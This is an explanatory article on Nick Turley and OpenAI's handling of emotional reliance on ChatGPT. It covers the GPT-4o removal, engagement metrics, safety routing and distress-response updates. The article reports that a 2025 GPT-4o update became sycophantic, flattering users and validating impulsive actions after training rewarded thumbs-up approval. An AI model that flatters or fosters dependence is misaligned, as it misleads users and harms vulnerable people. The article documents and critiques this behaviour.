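# Nick Turley on emotional reliance, mental health and user wellbeing in ChatGPT

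## Nick Turley's role at OpenAI and users' attachment to ChatGPT

Nick Turley is a product executive at OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He ran ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 until May 2026 and led it to more than 900 million weekly users. Some of those users came to see it as a friend or a partner. When that became a public issue in 2025, Turley was one of the few OpenAI executives who spoke about it on the record.

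Attachment is a user's strong feeling for ChatGPT or for a particular model, and it is not necessarily harmful. A model is the trained system that produces ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI replaces from time to time under the same product name. Emotional reliance is dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that may displace other people or harm daily life. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users instead of telling them what is true or useful, and it may contribute to both attachment and emotional reliance.

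### Career and change of role

Turley joined OpenAI in 2022 after product jobs at Dropbox and Instacart. Muppidi, Drew and colleagues profiled him for The Information when he was 30. They described him as little known to the public but among OpenAI's most influential leaders, and as one of the main managers responsible for ChatGPT's look and feel.

He left that post in a reorganisation in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, took charge of product strategy and Turley moved to the enterprise division, which serves business customers. Two people in effect divided Turley's former responsibilities. Ashley Alexander, a former Instagram vice president who had run OpenAI's health products, took over consumer products, and Thibault Sottiaux, the head of the coding tool Codex,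 became leader of a central team that was to combine Codex, ChatGPT and a web browser in one application.

Fidji Simo, the company's second-ranking executive, had been on medical leave while Brockman stood in for her. She then told staff in July that she would step down, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. The same article lists Joanne Jang, who had led work on model behaviour, among the year's departures. Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams and a co-author of OpenAI's main research on emotional use, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). No further move by Turley or Alexander had become public by early December 2026. OpenAI's audience had kept growing, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users.

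### What was known about emotional use before August 2025

The research that Agarwal co-wrote appeared in March 2025, five months before attachment to ChatGPT made headlines. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two parallel studies for it, a study of ordinary use and a controlled trial.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 automatic classifiers. Each prompts a language model to answer one question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. Five check for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. The other 20 check for specific signs, and the program applied them only where it had found a related theme. The team ran the classifiers on more than 3 million English-language conversations without anyone reading them. It compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice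 Mode, ChatGPT's feature for live spoken conversation, with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

Among roughly 6,000 power users, most almost never triggered a given classifier for emotional content. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most users' behaviour stayed flat or became less emotional, while a small group became more emotional.

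OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the two institutions' joint summary, concluded that emotional engagement is rare in real-world use. That is a fair description of conversations, but it is less reassuring about people, since ChatGPT already had over 400 million weekly users and even a very small share of them is many people.

Phang and colleagues also surveyed both groups in November 2024, using a pop-up with eleven questions, and received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users. The differences between the groups were small. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority in either group held these views. They also reported slightly more distress when the chatbot's voice or personality changed, a result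 that looks more important in hindsight. Because people chose whether to answer, the results cannot be used to estimate how common such feelings are among all users.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the controlled trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They recruited 2,539 adults, of whom 981 completed the study, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The model was GPT-4o, then the default. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a mode (text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging and expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics, or anything the participant liked).

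Questionnaires measured four outcomes. Emotional dependence, the one closest to emotional reliance, meant distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences. The table gives the main regression coefficients at week four, adjusted for each person's starting score. A plus sign means a higher score.

| Outcome (scale) | More time per day | Neutral voice against text | Engaging voice against text |
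|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Contact with real people (0–5) | −0.05 | no clear difference | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent. This is only a correlation, because Fang and colleagues assigned the mode and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. A bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more talkative. The same caution applies to the finding that people who trusted the chatbot more, or saw it as a friend, were more dependent at the end. As a group, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and saw slightly less of other people. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change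 of season could explain both shifts.

The evidence on voice is stronger because participants were randomly assigned to a mode. With time spent held equal, both voices were associated with less loneliness and less dependence than text. This advantage faded as daily use rose, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text. Even this comparison is not purely experimental, because the assigned mode also changed how long people used ChatGPT (4.35 minutes a day by text, 6.16 with the engaging voice). Holding time equal therefore removes part of the voice's effect.

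Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Among heavy users, dependence rose more steeply with non-personal topics. People may find it harder to give up a chatbot that helps them budget every evening than one that asks about treasured memories.

In a preliminary check of 398,707 conversations outside the trial, Phang and colleagues found most emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, text produced more of them than voice did. The most likely explanation is that people who want an intimate conversation choose to speak, whereas participants in the trial had no choice.

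The trial's findings are limited by how little participants used the model. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. After the first week, the mean score for dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. The trial therefore describes mild effects in people whom researchers paid $100 to chat briefly. It offers little guidance on people who had talked to the same model for hours a day over a year, and people with long habits of that kind were about to lose access to their model.

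### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users knew GPT-4o for its warmth and its sycophancy, which became so strong after an update in April 2025 that OpenAI withdrew the update. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's advances over GPT-4o. At the launch demonstration, staff had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from most accounts the same day.

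Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the response "the largest user backlash in the company's history". On Reddit, people wrote that they had lost their only friend overnight, or that it felt as if someone had died. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares Japanese- and English-language comments, including one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning and one from an English speaker who likened the change to losing a companion.

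Not everyone who posted about the removal was grieving. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of 1,482 posts, found relational attachment in about 27% of them and practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model's habits, in about 13%. Some posts contained both, which leaves roughly two-thirds with neither. Many users objected on principle to losing the choice.

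On 12 August, five days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o was back as an option for all paying users, according to Heath's article in The Verge, *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. Free users did not get it back.

Turley gave his account the same day in an interview with Alex Heath, published as *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. He said that not continuing to offer GPT-4o, "at least in the interim, was a miss". He denied that cost had been the motive and said OpenAI had wanted to make the product simpler, because most people find a list of models confusing and want the product to choose for them. OpenAI had kept the old models for subscribers to its $200 plan, and Turley said the mistake was not realising how many devoted users were on cheaper plans. He also said he was surprised by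 how strongly people felt about one model's personality.

Turley's admission was about how OpenAI managed the change. He did not say that the company was wrong to replace GPT-4o, or to build a model to which people grew so attached. Altman was similarly measured when he and Turley met reporters for dinner two days later. He said the company had "screwed some things up", but that only a very small percentage of users were in parasocial relationships with a model, meaning one-sided bonds like those fans form with celebrities.

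Turley also told Heath that if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, "we'd want to give people a heads-up on when and how", as it already did for software developers and enterprise customers. He didn't say how much notice users would get, and added that he would love to keep the model if there was no major reason to drop it. 9to5Mac quotes Altman as promising "plenty of notice".

### The retirement of February 2026

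On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said in an unsigned announcement that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its main reasons were that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, with settings to adjust the tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It did not cite safety, although it was by then facing lawsuits over ChatGPT's conduct with people in distress.

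In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculated for Fortune that the 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The same share of the 700 million weekly users Turley had cited the previous August would be 700,000. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so if the company counted free users in the total, 0.1% understates how popular the model remained among people who could choose it.

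OpenAI kept Turley's promise literally, by telling users the date and the arrangements beforehand, which it had not done in August. But it is debatable whether fifteen days is "plenty of notice", especially against the notice given to enterprise customers, with whom Turley himself had drawn a comparison. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations on business, enterprise and education plans kept GPT-4o inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement. Individual subscribers, among them the people most likely to be attached to the model, had less than a quarter of that time.

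They protested more loudly than they had the first time. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that activity peaked around the retirement. Of the posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping the model, 37% appealed to trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 29% to users' rights and fair treatment. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten each, so they are better evidence of how strongly a committed group felt than of how large it was.

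Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that healthy users would probably cope with losing GPT-4o, but that the most attached might grieve as they would for a friend. "They're losing their support system", she said. Some users tried to rebuild GPT-4o through the API, the paid service that lets developers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. This became harder on 17 February, four days after GPT-4o was retired from ChatGPT, when OpenAI removed the API version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT. The most recent fixed copy still available dated from November 2024.

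## Turley's position: offer support without encouraging dependence

In three interviews over about six weeks in the summer of 2025, Turley argued that ChatGPT should help people with personal problems, including people who are struggling, and that OpenAI has no business incentive to keep them talking. OpenAI (2025) released the first on its own podcast on 1 July. Turley explained his reasoning at greater length to Rachitsky in *Nick Turley*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast recorded the day before GPT-5 launched. Heath then interviewed him while users were still protesting the loss of GPT-4o.

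### Friendship as a side effect

Heath read Turley some comments from users who felt they had lost a friend. Turley replied that OpenAI's goal is to help people with their long-term problems, which often means they spend less time in the product. He said he had not wanted to build something that a user would call "my only and best friend". He said this "feels like a side effect" and is worth studying closely.

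The relationship Turley wanted users to have with ChatGPT has much in common with friendship. He had told Rachitsky that "building a relationship with this technology" was incredibly important, because even a very capable assistant is of little use until it knows its user. He hoped better memory would make people feel that ChatGPT was their own AI, and he was excited that some already had "a buddy to talk to about really difficult things". He also had reservations about making software seem human. He disliked the word "assistant" partly because it suggests a person, and he found using all software through a chatbot an almost dystopian idea.

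Turley seems to distinguish between a chatbot that knows its user well and one that replaces other people. That distinction is reasonable, but OpenAI cannot easily build only the first kind, because the same memory and warmth may make ChatGPT a well-informed adviser for a sociable person and the only friend of an isolated one.

Calling something a "side effect" also implies that it was unintended, but people can foresee effects they do not intend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation into the company's handling of vulnerable users. They describe a dispute inside OpenAI in 2020, two years before Turley joined. Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, was using OpenAI's language model, and some of its users wrote that they needed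 their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Employees disagreed about whether to allow this, and OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the newspaper that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Turley did not claim otherwise. He told Heath that OpenAI had long worried about people relying too much on AI.

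### The case against refusing personal topics

Having ChatGPT decline to discuss relationships or distress would avoid much of this risk, but Turley told Heath that it would be "the easy way out". He argued that some people have no one to talk to and that ChatGPT could be a sparring partner for them. He told Rachitsky that most technology companies run away from such uses once they reach a certain size, but that OpenAI should "run towards them" and make them work well. Similarly, he thought OpenAI would deeply regret it if it had a model that did very well on medical tests but blocked medical questions to avoid every possible harm.

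As Turley describes it, supporting a user does not always mean giving an answer. If someone asks whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through and let them decide. It may need to direct someone in difficulty to outside help. When Rachitsky mentioned that he and his wife had asked ChatGPT to settle an argument about reheating food, Turley asked whether it had given a verdict or helped them resolve the argument themselves. He said his team was spending a lot of time on details like this.

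His argument has merit, because a refusal does not give a lonely person anyone else to talk to. But for that person, his aims of offering support and not encouraging dependence conflict. If ChatGPT becomes their only confidant, that is close to the outcome he says he did not want. His evidence of benefit was also thin. He cited users who said that ChatGPT had saved their marriage, but they are not the isolated users on whom his argument depends. The controlled trial of March 2025 can't settle the question either, since its participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day.

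Turley had acknowledged the danger on the OpenAI podcast in July. He said more and more young people were using ChatGPT as a "thought partner", which was often helpful but sometimes harmful, and that OpenAI had to detect the harmful cases and make the model behave properly in them. His position depends on the company's ability to do that.

### The family-member test

Turley told Heath that the work would continue until OpenAI could "unequivocally endorse the product to a struggling family member". He asked listeners to imagine someone they knew who had just been through a breakup or felt lost in life, and to consider whether they would confidently recommend ChatGPT to that person.

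OpenAI had published a milder version of the test on 4 August, in an unsigned post that Turley said he had spent a lot of time on. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) asks whether OpenAI's staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This version is milder because recommending a product is a greater commitment than feeling reassured about a loved one who already uses it.

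Heath observed that ChatGPT apparently had not met the bar, but that people in difficulty were using it anyway. Turley answered that he did not know if he could "confidently say that the bar hasn't been met". He admitted that the product had sometimes fallen short of OpenAI's expectations, then talked about how much good it could do. This was evasive, because he neither claimed to have met his own standard nor admitted to missing it. Moments later he said that he wanted "to get to an unequivocal yes", which implies that he had not yet done so. He added that he wanted to feel comfortable telling people to use ChatGPT more when they are struggling. That is hard to reconcile with his view that a better product often means less time spent in it, unless he meant that people should use it more often but for less time.

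The test has no criteria, no deadline and no outside judge, so OpenAI alone decides when it has passed. It also leaves out the users who matter most to Turley's case, those who talk to ChatGPT because they have nobody else. Unlike a struggling relative of an OpenAI executive, they have no one who might notice if the conversations were going badly.

Turley sounded more confident the following March, in BG2Pod's interview *ChatGPT* (2026). He said that people increasingly treated ChatGPT as a true thought partner and got a lot of value from its help with relationship problems, but he didn't mention the test.

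### Incentives and what OpenAI measures

Turley's main reason for trusting OpenAI to get this right is its business model. He told Heath that the company has no particular incentive to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT, because the product is free and those who like it subscribe. "There's no other angle there", he said. On both podcasts he cited the maxim that incentives determine outcomes. He contrasted OpenAI with social media companies, whose business he thinks conflicts with their users' interests.

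This argument was sound in 2025 as a claim about time. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten minutes a day as for three hours, but OpenAI must pay for the computing power each answer uses, so long conversations cost the company money. The argument may weaken if OpenAI drops unlimited plans, which Turley told BG2Pod might come to make as little sense as unlimited electricity. He was thinking of people who use ChatGPT for demanding work, but any plan that charges by use gives the seller a reason to want more use.

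Even with a flat fee, OpenAI has a reason to keep people subscribed, and someone who feels unable to do without ChatGPT is unlikely to cancel. It therefore matters which kinds of loyalty the company tries to increase. In the August post, OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success and said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

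A product's daily active users are the different people who use it on a given day, however long each of them stays. Suppose one person spends ten minutes asking ChatGPT for a recipe and another talks to it for three hours. If the second person cut back to ten minutes, total time would fall from 190 minutes to 20, but there would still be two daily active users. The table compares three patterns of use over a week.

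| Pattern of use | Minutes in the week | Contribution to average daily users | Contribution to weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour on Sunday | 60 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Ten minutes every day | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| Three hours every day | 1,260 | 1 | 1 |

A company that wants more daily users gets no closer to that goal when someone goes from ten minutes a day to three hours. It does get closer when someone who came only on Sundays starts coming every day, because that person is then counted seven times a week instead of once, even if they spend only ten more minutes a week in total. Aiming for daily users therefore rewards habit but not long sessions. Some habits are good for people, but a person who depends on a chatbot for comfort is also likely to want it every day, and the count is the same in either case.

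Turley prefers to measure use over longer periods, which gives less weight to habit. He told Rachitsky that OpenAI does not care "at all" how much time people spend and looks at retention, the share of users who come back after a given period. His usual example was three months. When BG2Pod's interviewer asked him to divide 100 points among possible measures, he gave all of them to long-term retention. Someone who uses ChatGPT once a quarter for tax questions can count as retained on that measure, just like someone who confides in it every night. His claim about incentives is therefore more convincing if OpenAI bases its decisions on three-month retention than if it bases them on daily use. Employees' accounts of two occasions in 2025 suggest that it relied on daily use.

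### The April 2025 update

In April 2025, Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by then, whether users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Engineers had produced many candidate versions. OpenAI gave the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test, to compare how people responded to each. The clear winner was called HH internally. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

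The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand. A team member told the newspaper that it had seemed off because it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in extravagant language. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the launch on 25 April. Users immediately complained about the flattery, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

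OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the training went wrong. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

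OpenAI admitted that launching the update because test users liked it, despite its expert testers' doubts, was "the wrong call". The company wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal review, but OpenAI would then have had a more specific warning than it described in its post.

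OpenAI trained the model partly on what people approved of in the moment and chose it partly because they came back the next day. The result was a chatbot that OpenAI itself said could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. This could happen without anyone wanting longer sessions, so Turley's claim about time spent can be true and still offer little protection.

Turley drew a different lesson, telling Rachitsky that advice that merely sounds good in the moment is "really dangerous" and that clear incentives help OpenAI recognise such behaviour as a bug. He said OpenAI had begun measuring sycophancy before every release, and that GPT-5 had improved on it. The quick withdrawal supports him, since the withdrawn version had done well on return rates. However, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that Altman also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries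 report that OpenAI went back no further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Code Orange and the relaxation of October 2025

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. By August the default model was GPT-5, which validated users less. In October, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, which included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

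This is the strongest evidence against the idea that OpenAI's incentives take care of the problem, because the target was daily use and the stated worry was that people had not warmed to a safer model. ("Safer" is the reporters' word, not one they quote from Turley.) But the target does not show that OpenAI set out to make anyone dependent. A company can increase daily use by 5% by attracting new people or by making its product faster. It can also do so without new users if existing ones come an average of 3.15 days a week instead of three. The reported goal does not specify how the increase should be achieved.

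OpenAI told the newspaper that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company builds ChatGPT to help people thrive and reach their goals, and watches whether they return because this shows the product is useful. Her point about people returning closely follows the August post and has the same weakness, which is that people also return to things they cannot leave alone. OpenAI therefore needs other evidence to know whether the engagement is healthy.

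Turley has since told BG2Pod that a separate drive, the "Code Red" of late 2025, concentrated on reliability, speed, personalisation and how it feels to talk to the model. It had ended by March 2026. Personalisation and the feel of a conversation have much more to do with attachment than speed does.

Altman loosened ChatGPT's restrictions in the same month as the Code Orange, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that one led to the other. In mid-October he announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be more of a friend again. Users could choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. OpenAI had prohibited developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after the dispute over Replika. The company said it would ask a new council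 of outside experts how erotica might affect people's wellbeing, so it announced the feature before it had their answer.

The feature has not launched. When OpenAI postponed it, a spokesperson said that other work mattered to more users, including improvements to personality and personalisation, and that the company still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026, a decision that The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes to objections from staff, investors and advisors. The company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September the plan still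 had no launch date and the existing restrictions remained in force, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Advertising

Turley's remark that there was "no other angle" beyond subscriptions was a simplification. Later in the same interview, he told Heath that OpenAI was exploring taking a share of purchases made through ChatGPT and that he would not rule out advertising. He said OpenAI would have to be very careful to preserve its incentives if it introduced ads, and that ChatGPT might not be a suitable product for them. The vast majority of ChatGPT's users were not paying.

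By March 2026 OpenAI was running advertising pilots. Turley defended them on BG2Pod as a way to give more people access to the best models, since many people around the world have no credit card or do not use one for software. He said OpenAI had agreed on principles before it began, and he singled out the requirements that ChatGPT's answers be independent of advertisers and that the company respect users' privacy.

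Those principles address the risk that advertisers will influence answers or learn users' secrets, but they do not remove the incentive to keep people talking longer. In July 2025, Andrew Mayne, the host of the OpenAI podcast, told Turley that social media companies keep people online longer to show them more ads, and Turley replied that he felt lucky to have a product without that problem. An advertising business usually earns more when people see more ads, and longer or more frequent conversations create more chances to show them. Free users who talked for hours once only cost OpenAI money, but now they can bring in revenue. OpenAI may choose not to exploit this, but it would have to resist an incentive that Turley said in 2025 it did not have.

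## What OpenAI changed for users in distress and for teenagers

Turley said OpenAI had to catch harmful conversations, but in early 2025 it was poorly equipped to do so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

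OpenAI announced new protections from August 2025 onwards, mostly in unsigned posts. Turley himself explained two of them. He described help with personal decisions in interviews and defended safety routing in his own post.

### The first changes, August 2025

OpenAI introduced break reminders, pop-ups that appear during long sessions, in an unsigned post on 4 August. The original pop-up had the heading "Just checking in", a note that the user had "been chatting a while", a question about whether it was a good time for a break, and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI did not say how long a session had to last before the pop-up appeared, only that it would keep adjusting the timing.

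Users can dismiss the reminder with one tap, and neither button clearly means "stop". In *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, 9to5Mac was sceptical that such prompts work and wanted to see data. OpenAI still listed the reminders among its protections in October 2025, May 2026 and August 2026, each time without saying how many people take the break.

In the same post, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would handle high-stakes personal decisions the way Turley favoured, by asking questions and going through the pros and cons instead of choosing for the user. 9to5Mac pointed out that a user who dislikes the response can keep asking until they get a different one. The change therefore affects the default response, which can still help someone about to act on impulse. It may not reduce reliance, because talking a problem through with ChatGPT takes longer than getting a verdict from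 it.

The third change, which users never see, is a set of rubrics, or written criteria for grading a model's answers. OpenAI wrote them for conversations with many exchanges, working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, including psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners. Grading whole conversations matters because a sympathetic reply that is harmless on its own can do harm when it is the twentieth in a row to endorse a delusion. Rubrics also give OpenAI a standard other than users' approval, which had helped make GPT-4o so flattering in April. But rubrics only measure behaviour, so they protect people only if OpenAI trains its models to meet them or holds back a model that doesn't.

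### Safety routing

At the end of August, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. A week later the company published a 120-day plan, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). In it, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would soon pass some conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. A reasoning model works through the context before it answers. OpenAI had found in tests that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

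OpenAI began testing this system, known as safety routing, in September. Users noticed, and Turley responded with a post on X, which Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog. He wrote that when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics", a broader category than acute distress, the system may switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 built for such topics. It decides separately for each message, and the switch is temporary. ChatGPT "will tell you which model is active when asked".

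Turley did not explain why the system chooses a model for each message, but the advantage is fairly clear. Someone who mentions a bereavement while planning a trip should get the more careful model for that message and then return to their usual one. The disadvantage is that the chatbot's manner can change mid-conversation, just after the user has confided something.

Many paying users were furious. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn routing off or easily tell when it happened. One called the model menu "basically UI theater". Others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. A subscriber who started the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* said they were stuck on a restricted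 model whatever the topic. If that is accurate, the system did not always work as Turley said.

Turley's answer did not address consent. He compared safety routing to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to a reasoning model, but people who let ChatGPT choose a model have agreed to its choice, whereas these users had picked one and OpenAI overrode them. He offered no way to opt out and no automatic notice. The timing was also bad for people attached to GPT-4o, because OpenAI had given the model back to them in August and now withheld it for the emotional messages in which they were likely to value it most.

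One reasonable argument against an opt-out is that people in a crisis might be the first to use it. The argument for telling users about each switch is stronger, since a notice would not weaken the protection. Some notice appeared later. The Decoder reported that users at a public question-and-answer session held by OpenAI complained of replies labelled "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". The thread drew more than 1,200 comments, many of them about routing, and users said that minor things such as venting could trigger a switch.

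False alarms of this kind are hard to avoid. If 100 messages in a million come from people in acute distress, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 10,000 messages. Fewer than one in a hundred of those will be real cases. OpenAI has acknowledged the same difficulty in measuring how common such conversations are, since it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

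### The October 2025 model update

Routing helps only if the model that takes over responds well. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to improve its handling of distress, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It published results three weeks later in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the work. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts, and others analysed or rated the models' answers. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad behaviour in each type of conversation. The guide for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It doesn't treat affection for ChatGPT as a problem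 in itself.

OpenAI measured the update in three ways. Clinicians graded over 1,800 answers from the new GPT-5 and earlier models as desirable or undesirable. An automated grader scored the new model and its August predecessor on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type. OpenAI also estimated the update's effect in real use.

| Type of conversation | Undesired answers, graded by clinicians (against GPT-4o) | Acceptable answers, graded automatically (August GPT-5 → October GPT-5) | Failures in real use (OpenAI's estimate) |
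|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | −39% | 27% → 92% | −65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −52% | 77% → 91% | −65% |
| Emotional reliance | −42% | 50% → 97% | −80% |

All three methods point to a real improvement, but its size differs between them. On emotional reliance, failures fell by 94% (from 50% to 3%) according to the automated grader, but by only 42% according to clinicians. The gap is more puzzling because the clinicians' comparison was with GPT-4o, the more sycophantic of the two older models, so they ought to have found the larger improvement. Perhaps they were stricter than the software or saw harder conversations. Either way, the automated grader's 97% pass rate does not mean that clinicians approved of 97% of the answers.

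OpenAI reported the clinicians' results only as percentage reductions. A 42% reduction would leave 29 bad answers in every 100 if GPT-4o had given 50, and about six if it had given ten. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary conversations.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it is to discourage reliance in a conversation. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The improved model replies warmly that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them, and that the user deserves connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A therapist might well ask this too, but it also invites the user to keep talking to ChatGPT.

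OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, alongside its existing tests on suicide and self-harm. This could matter more than the October scores, because the company can now weigh a measure of reliance against the user return rates that favoured the sycophantic update in April.

### Warning signs across conversations

A system that judges one message at a time can miss a danger that emerges gradually. OpenAI partly addressed this in May 2026 with safety summaries, which it described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). When a conversation raises a serious concern, a specially trained model writes a short factual note about it. ChatGPT can use that note in a later conversation, where a request might otherwise look innocent. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them to personalise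 answers. It did not say whether users can read or correct them.

In OpenAI's internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, which is a concern if a mistaken summary makes ChatGPT treat someone as dangerous.

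The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They do not cover emotional reliance, although it also usually develops over many conversations and may not be visible in any one of them.

### The expert council

OpenAI promised an advisory group in August 2025 and introduced it on 14 October in OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). It began with eight members. Six remained on OpenAI's list in mid-2026:

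- David Bickham, who studies young people's media use at Boston Children's Hospital
- Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientific officer of everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with children and AI
- Munmun De Choudhury, who researches online technology and mental health at Georgia Tech
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychology professor at Hunter College who creates digital games for mental health
- David Mohr, who studies technological treatments for depression and anxiety at Northwestern University
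- Robert Ross, a former paediatrician and health foundation president

The other two were Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology, and Sara Johansen. By August 2026 Johansen had become OpenAI's head of mental health and wellbeing product policy, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). Critics noticed from the start that the council lacked a suicide prevention expert (*OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*).

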